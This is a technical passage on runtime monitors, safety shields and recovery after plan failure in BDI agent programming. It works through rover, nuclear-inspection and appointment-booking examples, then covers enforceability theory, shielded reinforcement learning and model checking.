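The shield on the inspection plan has a similar timing problem. It is meant to catch a mismatch between the radiation reading and the state of the barrel, such as high radiation next to a barrel that looks intact. But the test comes before the inspection, so the agent does not yet know the result. The inspection is the plan's only command, so there is no other test before the interpreter removes the shield. To catch the mismatch, the programmer would have to record the result as a separate event and test that.

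### Which events a monitor can prevent

The rover's difficulty is general. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the policy by blocking logins during that period. Another policy requires the system to deliver something within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this policy because the event that violates it is a clock tick, which the monitor can't block.

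*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) refines the division by also separating events the monitor can add from those it can't. The examples in this table are for a hypothetical rover.

| Type of event | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Sending a status message, if the monitor has access to the radio |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Driving, if only the agent can start the motors |
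| Insertable | No | Yes | Sounding an alarm that people can also set off by hand |
| Observable | No | No | A radiation reading |

The shields of 2022 and 2023 block events, so they can prevent a violation only if the agent is about to cause the violating event and the shield already has the relevant information. Such a shield can enforce "no move to the next waypoint after a high reading", because the violating event is a move, but not "never a high reading", because a reading reports a condition that already holds. With a radiation map or a remote sensor, the programmer could also forbid moves into high radiation, and the shield would then stop the rover at waypoint 1.

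A programmer who wants a shield for the battery rover has to reword its standing goal in the same way. A shield for "never an empty battery" would respond only after the battery was empty, so the property should forbid the move that would make an empty battery unavoidable. LTL has no arithmetic, so the plan has to compare the charge with the distance to the depot after each cell and add a belief, say `reserve(low)`, when the two are equal. The formula can then forbid any outward move between that event and the rover's return. On the run from A to B, the shield would block the move from the eighth to the ninth cell past the depot.

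This shield works only if the rover drives one cell at a time. If the whole drive from A to B is a single action, the agent tests it only at A, where the reserve is still ample. The shield therefore fails on long actions, as a threshold does.

### Events outside the plan

In the plan for the nuclear plant, the agent has to add the radiation reading to its beliefs with an explicit command, because the original shields record only events from their own plan. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge the limitation that such a shield cannot detect a violation that comes from another plan or another agent.

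This limitation is serious for a standing goal. Suppose the battery rover interleaves its intentions for A and B, and each plan has a shield that calculates the remaining charge from the moves in its record. When the intention for B first runs, the rover is at A with 28 units, but the shield for B has no moves in its record and calculates that 40 remain. A plan that reads the battery level directly avoids this mistake, but the programmer must still annotate every plan that could drain the battery, and no shield applies while the rover stands idle with its heater on.

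Their newer design, from 2025, passes every event the agent processes to all its shields, whichever intention or agent the event came from. A shield can then respond to outside events but cannot control them. If another agent violates the property, the shield can only stop its own plan from continuing, which the newer version does by suspending the intention. The design also assumes that the agent can observe every event relevant to the property, so it would not help with a faulty battery sensor.

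### Judging the next step or the whole plan

A shield also works before the agent acts, but it tests one command at a time, given what has happened so far. The checks made at adoption, which use summary information or synthesis, cover everything the agent might do to reach its goal.

The same kind of property can be used to check plans before execution and to monitor them at runtime. In *Shielded FOND*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues also use the word "shield" for a safety formula, but they give the formula to a planner. The planner looks for a strategy that reaches a goal in an environment where actions can have several outcomes. The formula must hold for every prefix of every trace that the strategy could produce, so the planner rejects an unsafe strategy before the agent acts.

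Suppose the rover is at A with 28 units and is about to drive to B. A planner with accurate figures would rule out the direct trip before the rover left, and could send it to recharge first. A shield that checks each one-cell move would let the rover pass the depot and stop it eight cells later, wasting 16 units on the drive out and back. The shield has the advantage when there are unmapped rocks on the track. The planner may then approve a trip that the rover cannot finish, while the shield uses the actual remaining charge and can stop the outward drive in time, if the way back is no harder than the way out.

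Outside BDI programming, shields often also use a model of the environment. A lecture announcement for ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, says that shielding uses a safety model of the environment to block unsafe actions, and that its central assumption is that an accurate model is available. With such a model, a shield can check whether the rover could still get home after its next step. Ferrando and Cardoso's shields have no model of the environment and check only whether the next command violates the formula. They can therefore allow a command that takes the rover somewhere from which every further command would violate the formula.

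## Recovering after a blocked step or a failed action

When a shield stops the rover eight cells past the depot on its way from A to B, the rover sits on the track with 8 units of charge and an unfinished plan. The agent then has to decide what to do about the plan, the goal behind it and anything the plan has already changed. It faces the same decision when an action fails for an ordinary reason, such as a jammed wheel.

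### Trying another plan for the same goal

When a plan for the goal `!reach(B)` fails, Jason posts the failure event `-!reach(B)`, and the programmer can write a plan for that event as for any other. Such a plan usually cleans up and then posts the goal again. If there is no such plan, the failure passes to the plan that posted the subgoal. The release notes for Jason (2008) list the reasons that a failure event can carry, such as a failed action or the lack of an applicable plan. The event also carries the command that failed, so the programmer can handle a jammed wheel differently from the lack of an applicable plan.

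The rover's simplest recovery plan, which just posts `!reach(B)` again, creates an endless loop. The interpreter takes the first applicable plan, the direct drive, and the shield blocks the same move again.

CAN, an abstract language modelled on several BDI platforms, prevents this loop by keeping track of the alternatives. When the agent takes up a goal, it collects all the relevant plans, starts an applicable one and keeps the rest in reserve. The notation P1 ▷ P2 means "run P1, and run P2 only if P1 fails". After the block, the only plan in reserve is the one via the depot. The rover drives the eight cells back, recharges, and reaches B with 25 units.

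Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* shows that agents written in CAN and its successor CANPLAN, which added planning, can persist too long with a blocked plan. In the paper's example, a thirsty agent goes to buy a can of soda and finds none left. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on having a drink. A CANPLAN agent might wait for the next soda delivery, although the shop has bottles of water. In the paper's revised language, CANPLAN2, the agent switches to water. It drops a blocked plan only if an alternative can start. If none can, it keeps the plan and waits, because the obstacle may go away.

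Waiting makes sense if another vehicle is blocking the track, but it is dangerous if the rover needs all 8 units to get home and its heater is on. Goals in CANPLAN2 can also have a failure condition, so the programmer can make the agent give up on reaching B once its reserve is low. Some other goal then has to bring the rover home.

An alternative plan can also break a standing goal because the failed plan has used up resources. If the rover arrives at B with 25 units, uses 6 on a failed scrape and then 10 on drilling, it has only 9 left for the 15-cell drive home. The drilling plan's context condition prevents this if it requires 10 units on top of the distance home, but not if it requires just the 10 for drilling.

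### Undoing the plan before trying again

The 2023 version of safety shields, by Ferrando and Cardoso, handles a blocked step by restoring and retrying. The agent undoes what the shielded plan has done and then pursues the same goal with a different plan. If the shield's record σ contains n events, the agent carries out their opposites in reverse order:

```
restore(σ) = [opposite(σ(n)), ..., opposite(σ(1))]
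```

The agent can work out the opposite of adding a belief, which is deleting it, but the developer has to supply a list of opposites for actions. To prevent a loop, the shield lists the plans the agent has tried and how deep in the stack it tried each one. The depth distinguishes a retry from a plan that deliberately calls itself. When the agent has tried every plan, the goal fails, and any failure plan the developer has written takes over.

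In the nuclear plant, the agent sends the rover back from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1 and starts the slower plan. Both plans begin with an inspection at waypoint 1, so the rover inspects the same barrel twice. The repetition is harmless here, but it would do harm if the repeated step used up a scarce chemical.

Anyone implementing the published rules has to add some missing details. The recovery rule applies when a shield's record violates the formula, but this never happens because the shield keeps blocked commands out of its record. The prototype therefore stores a separate note that a violation has occurred. The agent also has to remove a plan from the list of tried plans once the plan succeeds. Otherwise, the nuclear rover could not reuse its inspection plan from waypoint 1 at waypoint 3.

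Undoing a plan can strand the battery rover. Suppose the programmer has added a safety margin, so that the shield stops the rover six cells past the depot with 10 units left, 4 more than it needs to get back. The rover has made 18 moves, 12 from A to the depot and 6 beyond it. Reversing them brings it back to the depot with 4 units left. It doesn't recharge there, because the original plan did not include a recharge, so it continues towards A and its battery runs out four cells later. The failure plan in Ferrando and Cardoso's prototype contains no shield tests, so nothing would block these moves.

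Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that some actions are irreversible, but say the only side effect is that the agent has fewer ways to retry, or none. That understates the problem for a standing goal, because the rover cannot get back the charge it has used or undo its exposure to radiation. Ferrando and Cardoso's 2025 design applies shields only to beliefs and goals, partly because the effects of actions are often irreversible and unpredictable.

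When restoring, the agent also undoes only the shielded plan's own changes. If another intention has already acted on a belief that the plan added, the agent deletes the belief but does not undo what that intention did.

### Cleaning up instead of undoing

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, argue that undoing is often impossible and sometimes harmful. They let the programmer give each plan an abort method, a program that leaves things in a stable state and frees resources where it can. They also distinguish aborting a goal, when the agent no longer needs the result, from a plan failing, when the agent may still want the result and try again.

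Their example is an assistant program that helps Alice submit a paper to a conference. It has reserved a paper number and asked her manager for permission to publish when Alice finds that she cannot attend. The program then aborts the goal. It cannot unsend the request to her manager, but it can send a cancellation.

1. It aborts the subgoals in progress and waits for them to finish cleaning up. The plan for getting permission has an abort method that cancels the request.
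2. It runs the abort method of the main plan, which tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
3. It drops the goal. If it had been aborting only the plan, it could now try another plan for the same goal.

*Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) added a way to put a goal on hold. The agent pauses everything under the goal and then runs the suspend methods from the top down, because a plan's suspend method may abort everything below it. The agent also attaches a reconsideration condition and, by default, resumes the goal when that condition becomes true. If Alice cannot yet afford a laptop, for example, the agent suspends the purchase until more money comes in. The programmer can have the agent deliberate before resuming, since Alice may no longer want the laptop.

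A resumed plan continues from the step where it stopped, which can be a mistake if the rover has moved. Suppose the agent suspends the trip to B at the eighth cell past the depot, and a maintenance goal takes the rover back to the depot to recharge. The interrupted plan has seven one-cell moves left. From the depot, those moves would take the rover only to the seventh cell, where it would try to collect a sample that is eight cells further on. In the 2008 method, the agent tests the plan's in-conditions before resuming it. If they are false, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another. The programmer still has to include the rover's position in the in-conditions.

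In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) combined the two mechanisms and built a prototype. Of the six existing platforms they compared, only SPARK had abort methods. Jason, Jadex and GORITE could suspend and resume goals, but none of the six had special methods for suspending or resuming them. Harland and colleagues left proofs and the extension to maintenance goals for future work.

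### When the clean-up breaks a constraint

An abort method can be any program, including one that posts new goals. To prevent an endless chain of clean-ups, Thangarajah and colleagues (2007) assume that abort methods never fail and that the agent never aborts them. They concede that abort methods do fail in practice, in which case the agent stops executing the method and does not deliberate further. In SPARK, the programmer can specify a different response.

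This assumption fits badly with a standing goal. Suppose the rover has 8 units of charge, is eight cells from the depot, and has an abort method that stows its drill for 2 units before driving home. If the shield does not cover the clean-up, the rover stows the drill and then stops two cells short of the depot. If the shield covers the clean-up and blocks the stowing, the method fails, and the rover needs another plan to get home with its drill still out. Driving with the drill out is usually less harmful than running out of charge, but the rover can do it only if the programmer has written such a plan. The agent could also drop the goal without cleaning up, which Harland and colleagues consider appropriate in an emergency.

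The programmer can avoid this choice by including the clean-up in the reserve. If the rover is d cells from the depot and cleaning up takes c units, it should turn back while it still has d + c units. When c is 2, it turns back at the seventh cell with 9 units, which leaves 7 for the drive home after it stows the drill. The agent cleans up every active plan under the goal it aborts, so c has to cover the abort methods of all those plans.

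The repair plan of a maintenance goal can fail too. In *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013) describe a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 10% or more. The rover has a preventive goal of charging to 60% and a recovery goal of charging to 30%. They suggest as future work that the agent should try the recovery goal if the preventive one fails. For now, the programmer would have to write this fallback into the preventive plan. If the maintenance goal itself fails, emergency programming takes control from the agent.

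### Stopping an action that has already started

The 2015 abort methods let any action in progress finish. If the drive from A to B is a single action, an order to abort it takes effect only when the rover reaches B, with 1 unit left. Dennis and Fisher, in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, solve this by giving each long action three conditions that the agent tests while the action runs.

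| Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The action has finished and succeeded | It continues the plan |
| The action has finished and failed | It discards the plan and reconsiders the goal |
| The action is still running but should stop | It runs a paired abort action, then treats the plan as failed |

In their example, a robot with damaged motors is heading for the point (0, 2). Between two readings, it moves from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.6, 1.6), so its distance from the target grows from about 0.71 to 0.72. This meets the abort condition, so the agent stops the motors. The abort condition "past the depot, with no more charge than the distance back" would stop the battery rover eight cells past the depot, even if the whole drive were one action. Abort conditions therefore avoid the problem that long actions cause for thresholds and shields, provided the agent gets frequent readings during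 the drive.

The abort action can also fail. Dennis and Fisher treat it as failed if the motors are still running half a second after the command. Under their rules, the agent then reconsiders the goal while the robot is still moving, so its next plan should deal with the motors first.

### Waiting until the cause has gone

The clean-up methods depend on a programmer to specify when a suspended goal may resume. In Ferrando and Cardoso's 2025 design, the agent can generate that condition itself. If the plan's next step would break the property, the agent delays the step until a later event makes it acceptable. If an event from outside the plan has broken the property, the agent suspends the intention and creates a recovery shield, which is the condition for resuming it.

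Let σ be the safety shield's record of n events, and let j be the first position where the record violates the formula. The agent applies the following rule to each event from position j to n and joins the results with "and".

```
gen(+belief) = eventually -belief
gen(-belief) = eventually +belief
gen(+!goal)  = eventually -!goal
gen(-!goal)  = eventually +!goal

ψ = gen(σ(j)) and ... and gen(σ(n))
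```

The recovery shield starts with an empty record. When the events since the suspension satisfy ψ, the agent resumes the intention.

Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate this with a personal assistant that books a dentist's appointment. The booking plan has the shield "always not `+blocked(15)`", meaning that nobody may mark 15:00 as unavailable while the plan runs.

| Time | Event | What the assistant does |
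|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The user asks for an appointment at 15:00 | It adopts the booking plan with its shield |
| 1 second | A friend suggests the cinema, and the user blocks 15:00 | It suspends the booking and generates the condition "eventually `-blocked(15)`" |
| 6 seconds | The friend cancels, and the user unblocks 15:00 | It resumes the booking and completes it |

The assistant did not have to start again and the programmer did not have to write a recovery plan, but suspending the intention does not withdraw anything the assistant has already sent. The plan's first command sends the request to the dentist, which should happen about a second before the user blocks the time. If the friend had not cancelled, the user would have gone to the cinema and the dentist would still have had the request for 15:00. The assistant therefore also needs a suspend method that withdraws the request,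 like the one that cancels Alice's.

### Whether the booking can really resume

Under the published rules, the resumed booking would still count as a violation. When the agent resumes an intention, each safety shield keeps its old record and adds the events that occurred during the suspension, in order to reveal any new problems. In the dentist example, the record now contains `+blocked(15)` followed by `-blocked(15)`. The formula "always not `+blocked(15)`" is false for this record, and no later event can make it true.

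If the plan then posted a subgoal, the shield's test would fail and the agent would suspend the intention again. The first violating event would still be `+blocked(15)`, so the new recovery condition would cover both events:

```
eventually -blocked(15) and eventually +blocked(15)
```

The user would have to block and unblock the time again, and even then the agent would suspend the booking at its next subgoal.

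The booking plan has no subgoals, but the prototype tests every command. If a test fails, the prototype suspends the intention and tests the same command again when the intention resumes. A standard monitor would return the same verdict, because a verdict of "violated" is permanent. Since the booking succeeds in the case study, the prototype presumably resets or replaces the monitor, but Ferrando and Cardoso do not explain how.

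Starting each shield with an empty record on resumption would fix the dentist case but could be dangerous for the battery rover. The rover's shield forbids outward moves from when the reserve runs low until the rover next returns to the depot. If the agent suspended the trip after the reserve ran low and resumed it with an empty record, the shield would have lost the event `+reserve(low)` and would allow the rover to keep moving outward.

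A better solution is to reword the property to concern the plan's own steps, for example "no booking step between `+blocked(15)` and the next `-blocked(15)`". The user's block does not violate this property. The agent only has to hold back its next step until the user unblocks the time, so the record stays free of violations and the agent needs no recovery shield.

Ferrando and Cardoso intend the recovery condition to re-establish the violated property in the trace, but they omit the proofs for lack of space. A safety property cannot be re-established in a trace that includes the original violation, so the condition can at most reverse the violation's effects. Ferrando and Cardoso do not claim completeness, so a suitable condition may not exist, and they accept that the generated condition may be stricter than necessary.

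The condition for resuming can require a lot more, because the rule covers every event after the violation, related or not. Suppose that, just after the user blocks 15:00, another plan in the assistant adopts the goal of answering an email. If both events are in the record when the agent suspends the booking, the condition includes "eventually `-!answer_email`". In Jason, that event occurs when the goal fails, so the booking could stay suspended if the assistant answers the email successfully.

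The condition can also be too weak, because reversing an event does not always reverse its consequences. Another of Ferrando and Cardoso's examples is a blood glucose test that requires fasting, with a shield that forbids the goal of booking breakfast. If another plan adopts that goal, the agent waits until the goal is deleted. This is enough if the patient has not eaten yet, but not if the breakfast plan fails at its last step, paying the bill, because the patient has already eaten by then.

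A recovery shield also doesn't make the agent do anything to meet the shield's condition. If the agent suspends the trip to B because of `+reserve(low)`, the rover stays on the track until another goal sends it to recharge. Recovery too depends on the assumption that the agent observes every relevant event. If nobody tells the assistant that 15:00 is free again, it never resumes the booking.

### What the earlier plan check is still worth

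A check made before the agent adopts a plan depends on the starting charge, the descriptions of the agent's actions and the goals it had at the time. A failure rarely makes all of these out of date. When the rover leaves for B with 40 units of charge and a choice of scraping or drilling, even a strict check passes, because the rover needs 15 units to get there, at most 10 to collect the sample and 15 to return.

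How much the agent has to recheck depends on what went wrong. After the rover has scraped without success, the figures for the remaining steps are still correct. Drilling takes 10 units and the drive home takes 15, for a total of 25, but the rover has only 19 left. The agent can therefore reject drilling by adding the two figures, even though the original check approved it.

| What happened | What the agent can reuse | What it has to check again |
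|---|---|---|
| A plan failed, and the agent wants to try another | The needs of the new plan and the remaining steps | Whether the resources left are enough for them |
| The agent wants to resume a suspended goal | The needs of the remaining steps, if they start from the same place | The in-conditions, and conflicts with goals adopted since |
| An action used more than its description allows | The figures for parts of the tree without that action | Every summary that includes the action |
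| The agent has to clean up | The needs of any steps that follow | The cost and effects of the clean-up, if the tree leaves them out |

When an agent resumes a suspended goal, the default procedure in the 2008 paper tests only the plan's own in-conditions. If the agent adopted a trip to A while the trip to B was on hold, those conditions may all be true even though the battery cannot cover both trips. The agent would have to compare the summaries again, as if the trip to B were a new goal.

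A strategy that the agent computed by synthesis already has a response to every failure that the agent's model includes. The agent needs a new strategy only if something happens that the model excludes.

Repeating a check doesn't help if the action descriptions are wrong. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues address this by having agents keep explicit descriptions of what their actions should do, and update both the descriptions and the plans when the actions stop working as expected.

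Suppose the rocks on the way to B are all within the first five cells and add six cells to the drive in each direction. Once the rover has passed them, it is five cells along the track, has driven 11 cells and has 29 units left. With the old figures, it needs 10 units to reach B and 15 to return, so the check passes with 4 units to spare. With the new figures, the return takes 21 units and the total of 31 exceeds the 29 left. The check fails, so the agent should turn back now, while the drive home takes only 11 units.

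## What each method can guarantee

An operator may want a promise that the rover will never break its standing goal. The programmer could base that promise on the claim that a plan checked before departure cannot violate the constraint, or on the claim that a monitored agent cannot. Each claim depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

### The argument from a checked plan

1. The descriptions of the agent's actions are correct.
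2. The check covers every way in which the plan can interact with the agent's other intentions.
3. Nothing outside the agent changes the facts that the check relied on.
4. The check covers whatever the agent will do if a step fails.
5. The constraint holds in every execution that the check covers.
6. Therefore, the constraint holds in the execution that actually takes place.

The check establishes only that the constraint holds in the executions it covers. Applying this result to the real execution requires the other premises.

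Action descriptions can be wrong from the start or become wrong as hardware wears out. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes a life cycle in which an action starts as functional, becomes suspect if it begins to fail, and becomes deprecated after repeated failures. Cardoso and colleagues had already outlined how an agent could rearrange its plans to do without a deprecated action, but they assumed that the agent could recognise persistent failure, an ability that did not yet exist. A plan that the agent checked while its drive motor was functional may be unsafe once the motor is suspect.

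A check can also miss an interaction. Suppose the trip to A with drilling needs 34 of the battery's 40 units. Another intention is to photograph the sky every hour, which uses 1 unit each time, but the programmer left this use out of the labels because it seemed negligible. If the trip takes seven hours, the two intentions together need 41 units.

As an example of an outside change, suppose the rover reaches B with 25 units, as the check predicted, and a rockfall then blocks the track behind it. The way home is now 27 cells instead of 15. Driving still uses 1 unit per cell, so the action descriptions are as accurate as before, but the rover doesn't have enough units to get back.

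Failure branches are easy to leave out of a check because the agent usually doesn't need them. A trip to B by scooping leaves 10 units to spare. If the scoop jams, the agent runs a failure plan that reverses the motor, which uses 4 units, and then tries again. After the third jam, it has used 12 units that were left out of the check, and it has 13 left for a drive of 15 cells.

With more computation, a checker can examine interactions among more intentions and more ways for each step to fail. The extra computation cannot reveal that a motor has worn out or that rocks are about to fall.

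### The argument from a monitor

A monitor checks the steps the agent actually takes instead of predicting them. As long as it checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a step comes from the original plan, a failure plan or another intention. A guarantee based on monitoring therefore depends on different assumptions from one based on checking plans before execution.

| What the argument needs | A case in which it is missing |
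|---|---|
| The monitor can observe every relevant event | A damaged cable leaks charge that the meter does not register |
| Something the agent controls causes the violation | The rover must be at the depot by dusk, and the sun sets while it is still on the track |
| The test comes before the act | The rover must stay off ice, but it detects ice only when its wheels slip |
| The agent has a safe alternative, which may be doing nothing | The rover is parked in the cold with too little charge to get home, and its heater is running |

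A monitor can usually enforce prohibitions, such as not entering a room or not sending a file, because the agent can comply by doing nothing. Standing goals are often harder to enforce because they require the agent to maintain something, such as a temperature or a charge. For example, a rover's battery drains whether the rover drives or waits, so stopping the rover does not keep it charged.

These premises also leave out the prediction needed to protect the battery. A monitor does not have to predict anything if the constraint concerns only the next step. But the rover has to turn back well before its battery is empty, so its monitor needs an estimate of the energy required to get home.

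### Sand on the way to site A

Suppose the first 10 of the 12 cells between the depot and A are soft sand and take 2 units of battery each to cross, while the agent's action description still gives 1. The agent expects the round trip to use 24 units and approves it. The trip actually uses 22 units each way, or 44 in total, which is more than the battery holds.

What happens next depends on what the monitor tests before each move.

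| Test | Where the rover turns back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is above zero | At A | The battery runs out 2 cells from the depot |
| The charge covers the way home at 1 unit per cell | At A | The battery runs out 2 cells from the depot |
| The charge covers the way home at its true cost | At cell 10 | The rover uses its last unit as it reaches the depot, without a sample |

The rover reaches A with 18 units left and needs 22 to return. The test is set at 1 unit per cell, so the rover needs only 12 to pass. It keeps passing on the drive home until it is three cells from the depot with 2 units left. Its last chance to turn back was at cell 10, where it had 20 units and needed 20. At cell 11, it had 19 and needed 21.

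The plan check and the monitor both lacked the fact that crossing sand uses 2 units per cell. If the agent had known this, it would have rejected the trip before leaving the depot and saved the 40 units that the third rover used driving out and back for nothing.

But unlike a plan check, a moving rover can discover how much battery each move actually uses. After the first cell, the battery reads 38 instead of the 39 predicted from the action description. An agent that compares its readings with its predictions can raise its reserve long before cell 10, and it can monitor the assumptions of a proof in the same way. The half-capacity threshold would also make the rover turn round at cell 10, even with no information about sand.

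### What stopping can enforce

In the sand example, the monitors had the wrong figure. A monitor cannot enforce some other constraints even when all its information is correct. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies three limitations of a monitor that can only terminate a program about to break a rule, and derives from them what such a monitor can enforce.

- It watches one execution, so it has to judge each execution on its own. This excludes rules about information leaks, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other executions.
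- It cannot use the future. If it rejects a partial execution, it must also reject every continuation, since the program might stop at that point.
- It has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that fits these limitations is a safety property. The strict standing goal "always p" qualifies, but the reactive version does not. Terminating the agent while p is false would make matters worse.

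Because a monitor cannot base its decisions on the future, it also cannot enforce some modest requirements. Suppose that whenever the rover opens its sample hatch, it must close it again. The rover could stop after opening the hatch, which would violate the requirement. A monitor that can only stop the rover cannot make it close the hatch, so it would have to forbid the rover from ever opening it.

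Schneider also pointed out that some safety properties are out of reach. Deadlines are an example, because a monitor cannot block a clock tick. Basin and colleagues made this exact by building their distinction between controllable and observable events into the definition of safety. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy the rule. For every possible trace outside P, there must be a finite prefix that

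- does not end in an event the monitor can only observe, and
- has no possible continuation in P.

A monitor can then enforce the rule if a program can always compute the test and the system complies at the start. If a finite automaton describes the rule, a program can decide whether the rule is enforceable, but this problem is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect it to take exponential time in the worst case. For rules that need a context-free grammar, which can express nesting of any depth, no program can decide this in every case.

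The battery rover's standing goal fails this definition if its heater can use up the last unit of charge, because the trace complies until the passing of time causes a violation. The reworded rule forbids any outward move unless the charge covers the way home. It meets the definition because only a move can violate it.

Schneider observes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every rule that follows from it, though it may also prohibit harmless executions. Whether "never an empty battery" follows from the rule about outward moves depends on how much energy the trip home takes. In the sand, the monitor that reserved 1 unit per cell enforced its rule on every outward move, but the rover still ran out of power. So monitoring, like plan checking, relies on correct action descriptions when the programmer translates the standing goal into a rule that a monitor can enforce.

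The rule about outward moves also permits the rover to stay parked at cell 10 while its heater drains the battery. A monitor that only blocks moves cannot send the rover home.

### Delaying, altering and adding events

Basin and colleagues credit Ligatti and others with stronger models of enforcement, in which a monitor can suppress or insert events as well as terminate the system. Ligatti and others introduced the edit automaton, which Cassar describes as rewriting a program's sequence of events before it reaches the outside world.

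An editing monitor can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose the rover may transmit a set of readings only if it goes on to transmit the checksum that completes the set. A monitor that can only stop the rover would have to block the first reading, since the rover might fail before it sends the checksum. An editing monitor can hold the readings in memory until the agent produces the checksum, and then release the readings and checksum together. If the agent never produces the checksum, the monitor releases nothing. This works because a message has no effect until somebody receives it. It does not work for a drive to A, because the rover has to make the drive before the monitor can find out whether it gets home.

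A monitor that can add events can help the parked rover by starting its motors and driving it back to the depot. The monitor then needs a route and a correct figure for the charge, like any other part of the agent that plans a journey.

Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, present a monitor that prevents a bad step so that the system can take a different one. They object to monitors that store bad events but can't cancel them, because these don't give the system that chance. They classify properties by how many steps a system may deviate before the monitor corrects it, and find that one step is enough for every safety property. Their monitor also handles components that act together. If two robots are carrying a beam and the monitor blocks a step by one, it has to hold back the other as well. They used their tool to keep robots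 in their correct places on a map and to prevent deadlock, in which each process waits for another and none can continue.

Researchers usually want a monitor to be sound and transparent, however it intervenes. A sound monitor prevents every execution that violates the property. A transparent one leaves compliant executions alone, or at least replaces them only with equivalent ones. A monitor that never let the rover leave the depot would be sound but not transparent. The half-capacity threshold is sound on the sand, but it is not transparent on a track whose last stretch slopes down to the depot, because it sends the rover home from cell 20 even though the return would have used less energy. Cassar adds that people tend to trust the monitor without checking it, so its designers should prove that it has these properties.

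### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to find the actions that bring the most reward. During training, the program has to try actions with unknown effects, some of which may be harmful. Researchers therefore use shields that contain a model of the environment. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a pre-shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

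The designer treats the environment as an opponent in a game and works backwards, as synthesis does, but from the states to avoid.

1. Mark every state that violates the constraint as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat this until there are no more states to add.
4. Allow an action only if no response by the environment can make it lead to a dangerous state.

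The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph. From any state that remains safe, the agent has at least one action that lets it stay safe indefinitely.

Suppose the rover in the sand has a heater that uses 1 unit per turn while it is parked. The first round of the procedure marks as unsafe every state away from the depot with 1 unit left, because driving and waiting would both empty the battery. The second round adds every state two or more cells out with 2 units left. When the procedure ends, the safe states away from the depot are exactly those in which the battery holds at least as much charge as the drive home actually uses. At cell 10 with 20 units, the shield allows the rover only to drive back.

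If the designer sets consumption to 1 unit per cell, the same procedure classifies cell 11 with 19 units as safe. The computation is correct, but the shield lets the rover strand itself.

The designer does not have to know where the sand is, though. Suppose the model states only that crossing any cell may use 1 or 2 units. The shield then reserves 2 units for the next move and 2 for every cell of the return. In the sand, it turns the rover back at cell 10. On firm ground, it lets the rover reach A with 28 units, because the return would take at most 24. A correct upper bound on the units used per cell is therefore enough. Under a similar assumption, synthesis made the agent refuse the trip to A, because in that case the agent had to guarantee the sample as well as the return.

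Which states are safe also depends on whether the rover can wait. With the heater off, a parked rover uses no charge, so every state with some charge left is safe. A shield for "never an empty battery", with the true energy use on sand, would then let the rover go to A and stop it on the way back, three cells from the depot with 2 units left. The rover would never get home, so the designer has to add the return to the constraint. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses the similar case of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. A shield can block the states from which the drone could no longer arrive, but this ensures arrival only if the drone keeps trying the actions the shield still allows. Otherwise the shield must force it to move, and the designer has to decide when.

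Planning for the worst case may leave no safe actions, in which case no shield exists. A designer who can accept some risk may use probabilities instead. An action then counts as safe if the agent could take it and still keep the probability of reaching a bad state within a set number of steps at or below a limit. This limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Suppose a short cut over rocks has a 5% chance of tipping the rover over, and the limit is 5%. The shield allows the short cut every time, because the rover could always drive carefully afterwards. After four short cuts, the chance that it has tipped over is about 19%.

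The article reports two demonstrations with a simulated drone that delivers packages. In the first, the drone had to avoid another drone, which was modelled in the shield as trying to collide with it. The shielded learner never violated the constraint, even during training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. In the second, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step, and the designers tried risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer collisions, but the 0% limit sent the drone all the way round a building. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with a limit of 3% or 5% than with a limit of 0% or no shield.

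These guarantees hold within the model. In its basic form, the method assumes a finite number of states, time that passes in steps, and full knowledge of the current state. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. Extensions handle partial observation and continuous motion but require more computation.

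### Proving a BDI program correct in advance

Model checking examines the whole program before deployment, whereas summary information and lookahead examine particular goals as they come up. A model checker explores all the states a model can reach and determines whether a formula holds. Yadav and Sardina designed a logic for BDI agents in which a formula can state that a group of agents, acting only on the plans in their libraries, can ensure a property such as "always some charge".

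To check a property of the form "always p", the algorithm starts with all the states in which p is true. It repeatedly discards any state from which the group cannot guarantee staying in the remaining set, until no such states are left. A shield's designer does much the same, but the model checker considers only actions that the agent's applicable plans recommend. A programmer can run the check with and without the plan library. If the property holds only without the library, the rover could physically get home from cell 10 but has no plan for turning round mid-drive.

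The meaning of a positive result also depends on which agents the programmer puts in the group. If the rover is in the group, a positive result means that some way of choosing among its plans keeps the battery charged. The rover might choose differently, as it did when it took the direct route from A to B. To prove that every choice is safe, the programmer can leave the group empty, since the property must then hold for all the choices the BDI agents could make.

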